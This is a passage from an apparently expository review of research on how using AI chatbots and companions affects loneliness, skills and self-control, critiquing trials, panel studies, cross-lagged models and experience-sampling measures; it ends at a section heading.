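The effect on loneliness is small. A difference of 0.10 would put the average person in the fourteen-day group at about the 46th percentile of the other group. The estimate is also uncertain, since the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. The interval at follow-up runs from about −0.30 to −0.03, so the two estimates are not good evidence that the effect grew.

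Zhao and colleagues suggest that people use AI in place of small exchanges with others. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. About 8% of comments from the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% described little or no change in their social lives. In daily surveys, the difference between the groups in how many people they interacted with grew over the two weeks, which may mean that habits were changing gradually. Going without AI had no significant effect on time spent working.

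People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had larger reductions in loneliness, but those who used it for more minutes a day did not. If AI replaces time with other people, heavy daily use should matter too. But people estimated their own daily minutes, and errors in those estimates would make any relationship look weaker. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to how long they have used AI.

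The higher ratings of competence and autonomy are the results closest to this report's subject, but they measure only how capable and free people felt. Some participants may have discovered that they could manage without the assistant, and others may simply have been proud of lasting two weeks without it. Neither feeling shows that they would write a better briefing alone. The autonomy result was also right at the usual threshold for significance after correcting for testing several outcomes.

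### Who agreed, who left and who complied

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 8% of them ended up in the trial. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, browse mainly with Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The last condition matters most because people who felt they couldn't work without AI, or were deeply attached to it, would probably have refused. People who already wanted to cut down had an extra reason to accept. The trial may therefore have missed the users AI affects most.

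By the final survey, 14% of the fourteen-day group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out. The team had chosen a one-day comparison partly to keep dropout similar. More of the fourteen-day group may have stayed because they could earn an $80 bonus, while the one-day group could earn only $5.71.

Unequal dropout biases the result if the people who leave would have changed differently from those who stay. The table gives a rough calculation for the final survey, using a measured effect of −0.10.

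| How dropouts' loneliness would have changed, compared with people who stayed in their group | True effect of stopping |
|---|---|
| The same in both groups | −0.10 |
| 0.25 SD less lonely in both groups | −0.07 |
| 0.25 SD less lonely in the one-day group only | −0.04 |
| 0.25 SD less lonely in the one-day group, 0.25 SD lonelier in the fourteen-day group | 0.00 |

The case in the last row could occur if people who felt miserable without AI left the fourteen-day group, while people with busy social lives left the one-day group because the surveys were hardly worth their time. If these differences were reversed, the true effect would be twice as large as the measured one. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to adjust for the unequal dropout and got similar estimates. Reweighting helps if the traits they measured predict who would have become lonelier, but nobody knows how the people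 who left felt.

Noncompliance is a smaller problem for the result. Among people who finished, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group stayed off AI for the whole assigned period. These figures come partly from participants' ChatGPT accounts, which list conversations from all their devices, and partly from their own reports. The extension blocked sites only in Chrome, so someone could have used a different assistant on a phone undetected, and admitting it could have cost them the bonus.

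Zhao and colleagues analyzed participants in their assigned groups even if they broke the rules. This approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, preserves the randomization but shrinks the measured effect. If a fifth of those told to stop using AI carried on and got no benefit, an average effect of −0.10 would mean about −0.12 for those who stopped. Hidden use would therefore tend to make the trial underestimate the effect of stopping.

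### Expectations

People who give up AI for two weeks know they are doing so. Those who have read that AI makes users lonely may expect to feel better connected and answer accordingly. The one-day group reduces this problem a little, since everyone had signed up to give up AI for a time, but by the second week only the two-week group was still going without it.

The follow-up gives some reason to doubt self-reports. People from the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the others did, but the difference was small and not significant in the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared. Those records are too imprecise to show that anyone exaggerated, and they don't cover other assistants. Still, people who were paid to avoid AI may want to believe that they are still using it less.

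Expectations could explain some or even all of a 0.10 effect, but the results don't suggest that people rated everything more favourably. If they had, their reported mood and general well-being should have risen too. They also reported more contact with other people, and it is harder to convince yourself that you met three people than that you feel less lonely.

Ibrahim and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their participants didn't know which style of chatbot they had. But researchers can hide the assignment only when everyone gets a chatbot, so they can compare styles this way but can't test whether using AI is worse than going without. Guingrich and Graziano's word games are a useful compromise because, although people know which task they are doing, both groups have a daily task and a reason to think it might affect them.

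Their follow-up, four weeks after the trial, also asked about behaviour instead of feelings. Of the people assigned to Replika, 22% said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of those assigned to word games. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than word games for people who hadn't sought out a companion. This is weak evidence about self-control, because continued use is a failure of self-control only if someone meant to stop.

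At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly on average, although the warm group had reported more sadness at parting. Politeness may have influenced the choice as much as attachment did.

### Trials that tested people's minds

Trials lasting weeks rarely include a scored test of unaided performance. The news study by Rani and colleagues did, but everyone in it used the chatbot. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 30 adults to do puzzles, reading exercises and other tasks with or without ChatGPT, twice a week for four weeks. Everyone took four parts of a standard intelligence test without AI before and after the four weeks.

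The ChatGPT group did better on several of the practice tasks, but the two groups' test scores changed by similar amounts. With 15 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, or about 0.6 standard deviations if each person's two scores correlated at 0.8. It could have missed even the larger effects in the last section's short experiments. The ChatGPT group also spent at most eight hours on the tasks, and nobody recorded how they used the assistant.

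This small trial shows why larger ones also need a comparison group. Vocabulary scores fell significantly in both groups, while arithmetic and picture-completion scores rose. If Benítez and colleagues had tested only the ChatGPT users, they might have reported that a month of using ChatGPT damaged people's vocabulary and improved their arithmetic.

AI researchers can look to smartphone research for a larger trial that removed a technology and tested people's minds. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people who agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started the block immediately. The other carried on as usual for two weeks as the comparison group, then had its own two-week block.

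Everyone took a test of sustained attention at the start, after two weeks and after four. The test is a version of the go/no-go task in which pictures fade slowly into one another. The first group's attention improved by 0.24 during its block, while the waiting group's didn't change. The waiting group's attention then improved by 0.28 during its own block. Across both groups, attention improved by 0.23 from the start of the study to the end of each group's block.

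These figures aren't on the same scale as the others in this section, because Castelo and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of their scores. If scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.8, the 0.23 change in attention would be about 0.15 on the usual scale. People's ratings of their own self-control rose by 0.66 on the study's scale, almost three times the change in attention. Self-control and attention are different, so the gap doesn't prove that people exaggerated. But without the attention test, nobody could tell whether anything had changed except people's opinions of themselves.

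Compliance was much worse than in the ChatGPT trial. Only 266 of the 467 people set up the blocking app, and 119 kept the block active for at least ten of the fourteen days. Attention improved only slightly more among those who complied (0.26) than in the whole sample (0.23). At least 62% of the people who finished the trial had not complied, so they must have gained about 0.2. A partial block may have been enough, or people who were trying to use their phones less may have tried harder on the test.

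Using a scored test therefore reduces the influence of expectations but doesn't remove it. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks might try harder on the test to show that their mind has sharpened, and extra effort alone can raise scores. Chatbots don't interrupt people the way phones do, so there is little reason to expect that blocking them would improve sustained attention. A trial with AI would do better to test people on the work they had been handing over to it.

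As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have taken AI away from regular users for weeks and then tested their thinking. Chen and Yu (2025) registered a trial, *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, that allows or restricts AI, but only while people do the test tasks. The University of Calgary's page *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes the closest match, a study that has finished recruiting but has no results listed there.

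Over about two weeks, participants in Calgary use AI normally, then have a block they can bypass, then a full block, and finally normal access again. They visit the laboratory five times for an hour or more of thinking tasks, while sensors record their brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil size. The block they can bypass is a promising test of self-control if the researchers also ask whether participants meant to stay off AI.

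The university's description doesn't mention random assignment. If everyone goes through the phases in the same order, practice on the tasks could make people perform better with AI blocked than at the start, even if the block had no effect.

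## What does following users for months or years show?

Even a well-run four-week trial could miss harm that builds up slowly. Researchers look for such harm with panels, in which they survey or test the same people in several rounds, or waves, over months or years. They don't assign AI use in a panel, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. People with smaller social networks were more likely to say they used it mainly for company, and people who used it for company reported lower well-being. Loneliness may have led them to the app, the app may have made them lonelier, or both. Overall, people who used the app more intensively reported higher well-being, but the link between using it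 for company and lower well-being was stronger among them.

### Differences between people and changes within them

A panel study can at least distinguish differences between people from changes within each person. Suppose three people report their weekly hours with an AI companion and rate their loneliness from 0 to 10, once in a month of light use and once in a month of heavy use.

| | Light month | Heavy month |
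|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 hour, loneliness 4 | 3 hours, loneliness 2 |
| Ben | 5 hours, loneliness 6 | 7 hours, loneliness 4 |
| Carla | 9 hours, loneliness 8 | 11 hours, loneliness 6 |

When the three people are compared with each other, each extra hour of use goes with half a point more loneliness. But all three feel less lonely in the months when they use their companions more, by one point for each extra hour. A researcher who pooled all six reports would find a correlation of 0.66 between use and loneliness, and might overlook this pattern and conclude that companions make people lonely.

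The correlation between people can also have the opposite sign from the correlation within each person over time, which would hide harm. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*, found that among 222 students, more frequent AI users had slightly better grades (a correlation of 0.17). Good students may have taken up AI sooner, and each of them could still learn less in the terms when they rely on it most. Students who often used AI for emotional support had less grey matter around the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Each student had only one brain scan, so the study can't show whether the grey matter shrank.

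Even a change within one person doesn't show what caused it. Ana may talk to her companion more because she is in a sociable mood.

### Cross-lagged models

A cross-lagged model tries to establish direction from the order of events. It fits two equations to successive waves:

loneliness now = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier AI use

AI use now = c × earlier AI use + d × earlier loneliness

The cross-lagged paths are b and d. If b is positive, people who used AI more at one wave were lonelier at the next than their earlier loneliness would predict.

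The classical version of this model can find effects that don't exist. Suppose AI use and loneliness have no influence on each other. Half the variance in each comes from people's stable levels, which correlate at 0.5, and the other half comes from unrelated passing influences that are gone by the next wave. Each measure then correlates with itself at 0.5 from one wave to the next, and AI use correlates with loneliness at 0.25, in the same wave or the following one. In standardized units, the path from AI use to later loneliness comes out as

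b = (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25²) = 0.13

and d has the same value. With 1,000 people, 0.13 is nearly five times its standard error, so a researcher could confidently report a vicious circle where there is none. The error arises because one earlier loneliness score is a poor guide to how lonely someone usually is, and AI use supplies some of the missing information.

The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model deals with this by splitting every score into the person's usual level and their deviation from it at that wave, then relating only the deviations to each other. Researchers can then test whether Ana, after a period of using AI more than she usually does, is lonelier than she usually is. *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* notes that this takes at least three waves. With two, researchers can't distinguish a stable difference from a change that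 fades slowly.

Removing stable differences between people can change the conclusion. In *Beyond access*, a study of older adults in China, people who consistently used digital technology in fewer ways were consistently more depressed, with a correlation of 0.56 between the stable levels. Within a person over time, the path from one to the other was −0.01 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.10).

The newer model still can't rule out temporary outside causes, such as a divorce that increases both loneliness and AI use. It can also miss lasting harm. If years of heavy use had already lowered someone's self-control before the first wave, the model would treat that low level as a stable trait and leave it out of the estimated effect.

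In *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, Du and Yu (2026) applied the random-intercept model to 387 Chinese literature students. Four times in 2025, the students rated how much they relied on AI for creative writing and how confident they were in their own writing. Students who were less confident than usual at one rating tended to rely on AI more than usual at the next (a path of −0.28). The path from reliance to later confidence was only −0.09, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.01.

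Du and Yu calculate that their study had a 53% chance of detecting an effect that small, and they don't treat the result as evidence that AI leaves confidence intact. Their study is good evidence that self-doubt leads students to use AI, but it doesn't settle whether using AI increases self-doubt. Average confidence stayed between 3.21 and 3.23 out of 5 all year, but students' writing could get worse without their confidence falling.

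### Companionship and loneliness over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys and 979 answered all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had recently used chatbots socially, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions.

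Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that increased use predicted increased isolation in the next survey. They measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted feeling less connected.

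In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is more stable, so a year of chatbot use would be unlikely to change it much. That is plausible, but measurement error could produce the same pattern. Answers to a single question are noisy, so adjusting for someone's earlier answer doesn't fully adjust for their earlier isolation, and the remaining differences can look like an effect of AI use. With a better measure, this false effect would shrink or disappear.

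The team also asked about breakups, house moves and other major events. These didn't predict more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the link. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger, since it appeared with both measures.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media posts instead of surveys. It matched companion users with similar people and compared how the two groups' language changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Companion users came to write more about other people, but also expressed more grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The grief is a reason to be cautious about blaming companions for these changes, since someone whose mother has just died may write about loss and also seek out a companion. Matching people on their past can't remove the effect of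 a later event.

### A year with Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey an average of a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so at the end, and they came to use them more for company and to confide in them more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being, mainly because it displaces time with other people.

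The year between the surveys is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Intensity of use at the start had almost no direct association with well-being a year later (−0.03, p = 0.51). Zhang and colleagues rely instead on the association between use and well-being in the second survey, after adjusting for both in the first. They also didn't ask about time with other people until the second survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might see friends less, talk to chatbots more and report lower well-being, even if the chatbots had caused none of it.

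Their estimates also don't support the word "mainly". A person one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, which accounted for about 0.02 standard deviations of lower well-being. The remaining association, −0.06, was no longer statistically significant, but it was still about three times as large as the part that time with others explained.

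Average life satisfaction was also lower in the second survey (4.41) than in the first (4.99). Everyone in the study used chatbots at the start, so we can't tell whether satisfaction also fell among people who didn't.

### Motives and later problematic use

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) builds on an experiment from the summer of 2024. For five weeks, 89 people used an assistant such as ChatGPT for at least ten minutes a day to talk about stress, personal struggles and similar subjects. Another 60 carried on as normal. Neither group reported becoming more dependent on AI.

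A year later, 114 of the 149 answered a new survey. The two groups didn't differ significantly in problematic use, dependence or loneliness. Few studies compare assigned groups after such a long gap, but with groups of 69 and 45 people, this one had 80% power only for differences of about 0.54 standard deviations or more. It also measures the effect of five weeks of assigned use a year later, not the effect of a year of use.

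Suh and colleagues then combined the groups and looked at why people had used AI. Stronger motives at the end of the experiment correlated with more problematic use a year later, from 0.31 for practical motives to 0.51 for social ones. The team proposes using motives as an early warning sign of problematic use.

But they measured problematic use only once, at the end, so they couldn't tell whether it had increased for anyone. A person who found AI hard to put down in 2025 may have found it just as hard in 2024. Motives were fairly stable over the year (a correlation of 0.75), so people with strong motives in 2024 may already have had the problem. The questionnaires also overlap, since using AI to avoid stress counts as a motive in one and turning to AI to relieve anxiety counts as a symptom in the other.

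Suh and colleagues also warn of a "drift" toward emotional use, which was more closely tied to problematic use than how often people used AI. But they didn't ask what people used AI for until the final survey, and they acknowledge that they would need repeated measurements to show any drift. Serious problems were rare. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

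### Records from work

None of these panels tested what people could do without AI. Some workplaces already have records of this, because their employees do part of their work with AI and part without it. These records cover real work, don't rely on self-reports, and often start before employees began using AI.

The best-known example is a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). According to Sánchez, it compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before four centres introduced AI with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

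The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers quoted in The Hospitalist. The researchers were surprised that detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. A lucky first three months at some of those centres could produce this pattern, but that kind of luck wouldn't explain a fall across all four centres together.

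A change in patients might explain the drop in detection. If doctors tended to use the AI for people at higher risk, the unaided colonoscopies would involve healthier patients, and detection would fall even if doctors had lost no skill. The study adjusted for recorded differences and still found lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69), but Sánchez lists the mix of patients, the season and longer-term trends as remaining explanations.

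Later studies haven't repeated the result. The Norwegian trial tested doctors after taking the AI away, so it can't rule out a loss that exists only while doctors are still using AI elsewhere. A study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe, is a closer comparison because it tracked colonoscopies done without AI after a hospital had introduced it. Detection did not decline, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may have improved naturally over the study's three years, which could have hidden a loss.

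Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. They looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. The colonoscopy evidence as a whole makes a large and general loss of skill unlikely, but a smaller or temporary loss remains possible.

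According to Suh and colleagues' summary, a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues (2026) found that immediate improvements in performance could conceal a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. A hospital that recorded only the quality of work done with AI would miss this loss. To measure it, the hospital would have to score some cases that specialists handled alone, both early and late in the year.

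### Why long studies are difficult

Practice on a test can mask a decline in long studies as well as short ones. A comparison group of light users reveals the decline only if both groups gain equally from practice. Researchers can also test new people at every wave and estimate the practice effect from the gap between their scores and those of returning participants, as long as the two groups are otherwise alike.

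A survey question can change meaning even when its wording stays the same. A student who agreed in 2023 that she relied on AI for ideas may have meant that she asked it for a few story titles. In 2026 she may give the same answer after having it come up with the whole plot. Her standards can also shift, so that an amount of help she once considered heavy now seems normal.

Du and Yu tested for one form of this problem by examining whether each group of questions was related to the underlying trait in the same way at every wave. This test can detect when one question stops tracking the others, but not a shift that affects them all equally, as would happen if everyone's idea of "relying on AI" changed in the same way. Researchers sometimes also change the questions. Zhang and colleagues first asked people to choose their main reason for using chatbots, then a year later asked them to rate several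 reasons separately. The ratings describe people better, but they are hard to compare with the earlier answers.

Dropout does more damage in a long study because more people leave, and they are seldom a random selection.

| Panel | Started | Finished | More likely to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Yu | 387 | 298 | No clear pattern |
| Suh and colleagues | 149 | 114 | Younger or more impulsive people, and those with a mental-health condition |
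| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 | 439 | Heavier users and people with higher well-being |

Suh and colleagues lost many of their impulsive participants, who were the most important to follow if AI weakens their self-control most. Among Character.AI users, the happy heavy users were the least likely to return, which could make heavy use and unhappiness appear linked among those who remained. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically. They could not contact about 60% of the original participants, who were no longer active on Prolific.

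The AI also changes over time, and Suh and colleagues say they can't separate changes in the systems from changes in the people who used them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed users between September 2024 and May 2026 without access to Character.AI's record of updates. If the company had made its characters warmer halfway through, people might have become more attached because of the update rather than the months they had spent on the app.

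Adding waves doesn't solve this. Researchers using cross-lagged models often assume, as Du and Yu did, that an effect is equally strong between each wave and the next. When products change quickly, that can mean averaging the effects of several different ones. People may also hand over much more work in an hour of use in the last wave than in the first. Researchers can record which model each person used and when it changed, and if a company releases an update to some users earlier than others, they can compare the two groups. But the assistant people use in the first year of a five-year panel will probably be discontinued long before the panel ends.

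## What can repeated questions in daily life detect?

Experience sampling means asking people brief questions repeatedly during their ordinary days, usually on their phones, about what has just happened. In a panel survey, a chatbot user may have to sum up from memory how well he has controlled his use over the past four months. Experience sampling can identify the evenings when he stayed up later than he intended, but most such studies last only a week or two.

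### One day of questions

Suppose the housing charity analyst wants to keep writing the openings of her briefings herself and joins a study of this kind. One of her days could look like this.

| Time | What triggers the prompt | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | Chance | Have you wanted to use AI in the last 30 minutes? | No |
| 11:15 | She opens the assistant | Had you meant to do this part yourself? | Yes |
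| 2:05 | Chance | Have you wanted to use AI in the last 30 minutes? | Yes, but I carried on alone |
| 4:30 | Chance | Have you wanted to use AI in the last 30 minutes? | None, she is in a meeting |
| 9:00 | End of the day | How much of what you planned to write alone did you write alone? | About half |

*Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* describes a study that sent people eight prompts a day at random times between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., at least half an hour apart, and a questionnaire in the evening.

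Random prompts can catch moments when a user wanted to use the assistant but resisted, which prompts triggered by AI use miss. If she is tempted ten times in a week and gives in four times, the triggered prompts will record only those four times. They are better for learning about the conversations. *Generative Confidants* (2026), for example, used a diary to ask people what had led them to seek emotional support from AI and how much they had trusted the chatbot during the chat. The evening report covers whatever the other prompts missed, but it relies on her memory of the whole day.

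### From wanting to giving in

Asking people whether they showed self-control today invites them to judge their own character. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) instead asked about individual desires. Seven times a day for a week, they asked 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, whether they had felt a desire in the last half hour. If so, participants rated how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their goals, and reported whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. The participants, mostly students, answered 92% of the prompts and reported 7,827 desires.

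*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) explains the model behind these questions. A desire becomes a temptation only when the person sees a reason not to act on it, and that conflict tends to make them try to resist. Self-control fails when they try to resist but act on the desire anyway. People failed most often with media use, such as checking email or social networks, where they gave in to 42% of the desires they tried to resist.

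The sequence adapts easily to AI.

| Step | Working alone | Talking to a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | How strongly did you want to ask the AI? | How strongly did you want to keep talking? |
| Conflict | Had you meant to do this yourself? | Had you meant to stop by now? |
| Resistance | Did you try to carry on without it? | Did you try to stop? |
| Outcome | Did you ask it anyway? | Did you keep talking anyway? |

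Researchers need all four answers because the failure rate alone can mislead them. Suppose the analyst wants to use the assistant ten times in one week in January. She resists six times and gives in on three of those, so her failure rate is 50% and she uses the assistant seven times. By June she has mostly given up on writing openings herself. She again wants to use the assistant ten times in a week, but she resists only once, successfully. Her failure rate has fallen to zero, but her use has risen to nine times.

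Fewer struggles can also be a good sign. Hofmann and colleagues cite a review suggesting that people with strong self-control rely on habits and avoid temptations, so they may seldom have to resist any. The analyst, for example, might report fewer struggles because she now drafts on paper in a room without a computer. To tell whether a decline is good or bad, researchers have to keep asking what she wants to do herself and, if that changes, why.

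A yes-or-no question about resistance also doesn't record how people resist. *Self-control in daily life* found that different strategies worked about equally well, and that using several at once worked especially well.

### Why ten answers are better than one

A single answer from a single afternoon says little about someone's usual self-control. Averaging several answers helps because good and bad moments partly cancel out. If one prompt ranks people with reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k prompts:

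reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one prompt has a reliability of 0.30, five prompts together would have a reliability of 0.68, ten would have 0.81 (3/3.7), and the 49 prompts in a week like the one in Würzburg would have 0.95.

The formula assumes that whatever makes one answer unrepresentative no longer affects the next. Ten prompts during one miserable weekend are much less informative than ten spread over a month, because the same misery affects all ten answers.

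### Changes within one person

The ups and downs in one person's answers may be measurement error even when the reliability for ranking people is 0.81. The table splits the variance in answers to two hypothetical questions.

| | Question X | Question Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 30 | 30 |
| Real changes from prompt to prompt | 0 | 35 |
| Random error | 70 | 35 |
| Reliability for ranking people, one prompt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
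| Reliability for ranking people, ten prompts | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reliability of one person's ups and downs | 0 | 0.50 |

Both questions rank people equally well, but every rise and fall in the answers to question X is noise. The last row comes from a different formula:

within-person reliability = real within-person variance / (real within-person variance + error variance)

Sending more prompts doesn't change the within-person reliability, because each moment still has only one noisy answer. Asking several questions at each prompt raises it. If question Y were one of four similar questions with independent errors, averaging them would reduce the error variance to about 9 and raise the reliability to 0.80.

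Researchers estimate a scale's reliability by checking whether a person's answers to related questions rise and fall together. *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* (Li, Yang and Bao, 2026) measured AI use and confidence with five questions each. Both scales had a reliability of about 0.96 for differences between students and 0.80 for changes within each student over time. Even the 0.80 may be too high, since a student in a good mood may agree more with every statement that day.

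Averaging does help detect slower changes, such as the difference between one week in January and one in June. With one prompt in each week, the smallest change detectable in a single person on either question would be about 4.2 standard deviations of people's usual levels. With 35 prompts in each week, it would be about 0.7, if the variation from prompt to prompt is independent.

### A scale for the last few hours

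Scherer, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Momentary Self-regulation*, set out to measure short-term changes in self-regulation directly. They started with questionnaires that 522 people had filled in for the project by Eisenberg and colleagues. Researchers usually prefer stable items, but this team rejected any with a retest ICC above 0.7. They then reworded the remaining items to begin "Since the last prompt" and sent them to 53 adults three times a day for two weeks.

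Stable differences between people accounted for 37% to 64% of the variance in the answers to each item. Scherer and colleagues treat the rest as fluctuation within people, but it also includes random error, and they don't separately report how reliably the items measure change within a person.

The final scale has twelve items on perseverance, attention, risk-taking and self-judgment. People who scored higher overall had fewer signs of problem drinking and less uncontrolled eating. These links are encouraging but preliminary. Scherer and colleagues preferred one way of computing the total partly because the resulting score was related to more health behaviours in the same 53 people. They measured drinking and eating only at the start, so the results don't show whether anyone drank more on days when their score was low.

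For studies of AI, the questionnaire's biggest gap is the ability to resist temptation. Scherer and colleagues tested an item about this, but it isn't among the final twelve.

### Short games on the phone

Researchers can also send people tasks. In *Measuring self-regulation in everyday life*, Zech, Waltmann and colleagues (2022) gave 488 people in Germany with mild to moderate alcohol use disorder four games of about five minutes each. In one, a version of the stop-signal task, players tapped to catch falling fruit but had to hold back if it turned brown. The others tested working memory, risk-taking and how much information people gathered before deciding. The researchers asked everyone to play each game twice on the first day, and 373 people played again three weeks later.

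| Game | ICC, sessions analysed separately | ICC, sessions analysed together | ICC after three weeks, analysed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Working memory | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.51 to 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.63 |
| Risk-taking | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Gathering information | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The stopping game's test-retest reliability of 0.51, from only 32 trials, isn't directly comparable with the 0.36 and 0.49 found in Cardiff students over 600 trials. Its sessions were on the same day, while the Cardiff sessions were three weeks apart, and people aged 16 to 65 probably differ from one another more than students do. Both differences tend to raise reliability.

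Analysing the sessions together raises the ICC because the model pulls each session's score toward the person's own average. Zech and colleagues cite simulations in which this brought estimates closer to the truth. The method is useful for ranking people but risky for detecting harm. If an AI user got worse at stopping between January and June, the model would pull the two scores together and make the decline look smaller.

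A combined score for stopping and working memory had a same-day ICC of 0.81 and correlated at −0.23 with the number of days people had drunk alcohol in the past three months. That is a stronger correlation with real behaviour than most laboratory tasks have shown, though it accounts for only about 5% of the variance in drinking. The drinking was self-reported and came before the games, so the correlation doesn't show that weak control led to drinking. Neither risk-taking score had a similar correlation.

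### Diaries of AI use

Several teams have published daily studies of AI use, but they mostly measured confidence, trust or feelings about work. Li and colleagues surveyed 260 Chinese design students at 8:30 p.m. on 14 class days. When a student used AI one standard deviation more than usual, their confidence in design work was 0.04 standard deviations higher on the next class day (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). When students were more confident than usual, they also used AI slightly more afterward (0.06).

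Both effects are tiny, and the second seems to conflict with Du and Yu's finding that students relied on AI more after feeling less confident. The two findings could both be true if confident students experiment with AI from day to day, while months of self-doubt lead to dependence. Li and colleagues asked how much students used AI, but didn't separate those who copied its output from those who examined it. They also didn't test design skills, so their study can't show whether the extra confidence was deserved.

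Of the published measures, cutting corners at work is the closest to self-control. Hai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace*, surveyed 229 hotel and tourism employees in China twice a day for five workdays. Employees felt more disconnected from their work on days when they worked with AI more than usual, and they cut more corners on days when they felt more disconnected. On the seven-point scales, one extra point of AI use was associated with 0.14 points more disconnection and, through that disconnection, 0.04 points more corner-cutting.

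Hai and colleagues report a reliability of 0.93 for corner-cutting, which mixes differences between people with changes within them. Since 36% of the variance was within people, the within-person reliability works out at roughly 0.8, so measurement error isn't the main problem. Employees rated disconnection and corner-cutting in the same late-afternoon survey, which makes it unclear which came first. People who have cut corners all day may feel disconnected as a result. The paper also lists a correlation of −0.37 between the two, although they rise together in its model. The minus sign may be a misprint, but someone should check it before relying on the result.

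Other diary studies measure things less closely related to judgment and self-control. *Examining the Impact of Daily AI-Supported Work on Employee Outcomes* followed 173 American employees for ten days and asked whether they saw AI-supported work as a challenge or a hindrance. *Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work* (2025) looked at what employees learned from AI and what made learning harder. The ChatGPT deactivation trial also used daily surveys, mainly about social contact.

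Diefenbach, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable AI*, had 32 students keep a diary for ten days of what they gained and lost through AI. The students described 232 losses, and lost skills were the most common kind, at 23%. However, the instructions asked for losses, and many entries were opinions about society, such as worries about unemployment, so the 23% reflects what students worry about and doesn't measure how many had lost a skill.

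None of these studies scored users' judgment or tracked what happened after someone felt tempted to use AI. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for frequent measurement of young people's chatbot use and suicide risk to show how the two change within a person. Phone research offers a model for measuring self-control. In *Caught in the moment*, 221 students reported their level of procrastination five times a day for 30 days while software recorded their phone use. Procrastination was associated with more phone use, but the link was weak and varied from person to person.

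A measure of judgment would be fairly easy to add. Each morning, the analyst could estimate the chance that she will finish her draft without AI, and each evening she could report whether she did. After 40 days, researchers could calculate a Brier score for her forecasts, although this would test only how well she knows her own habits.

### Busy evenings and missing answers

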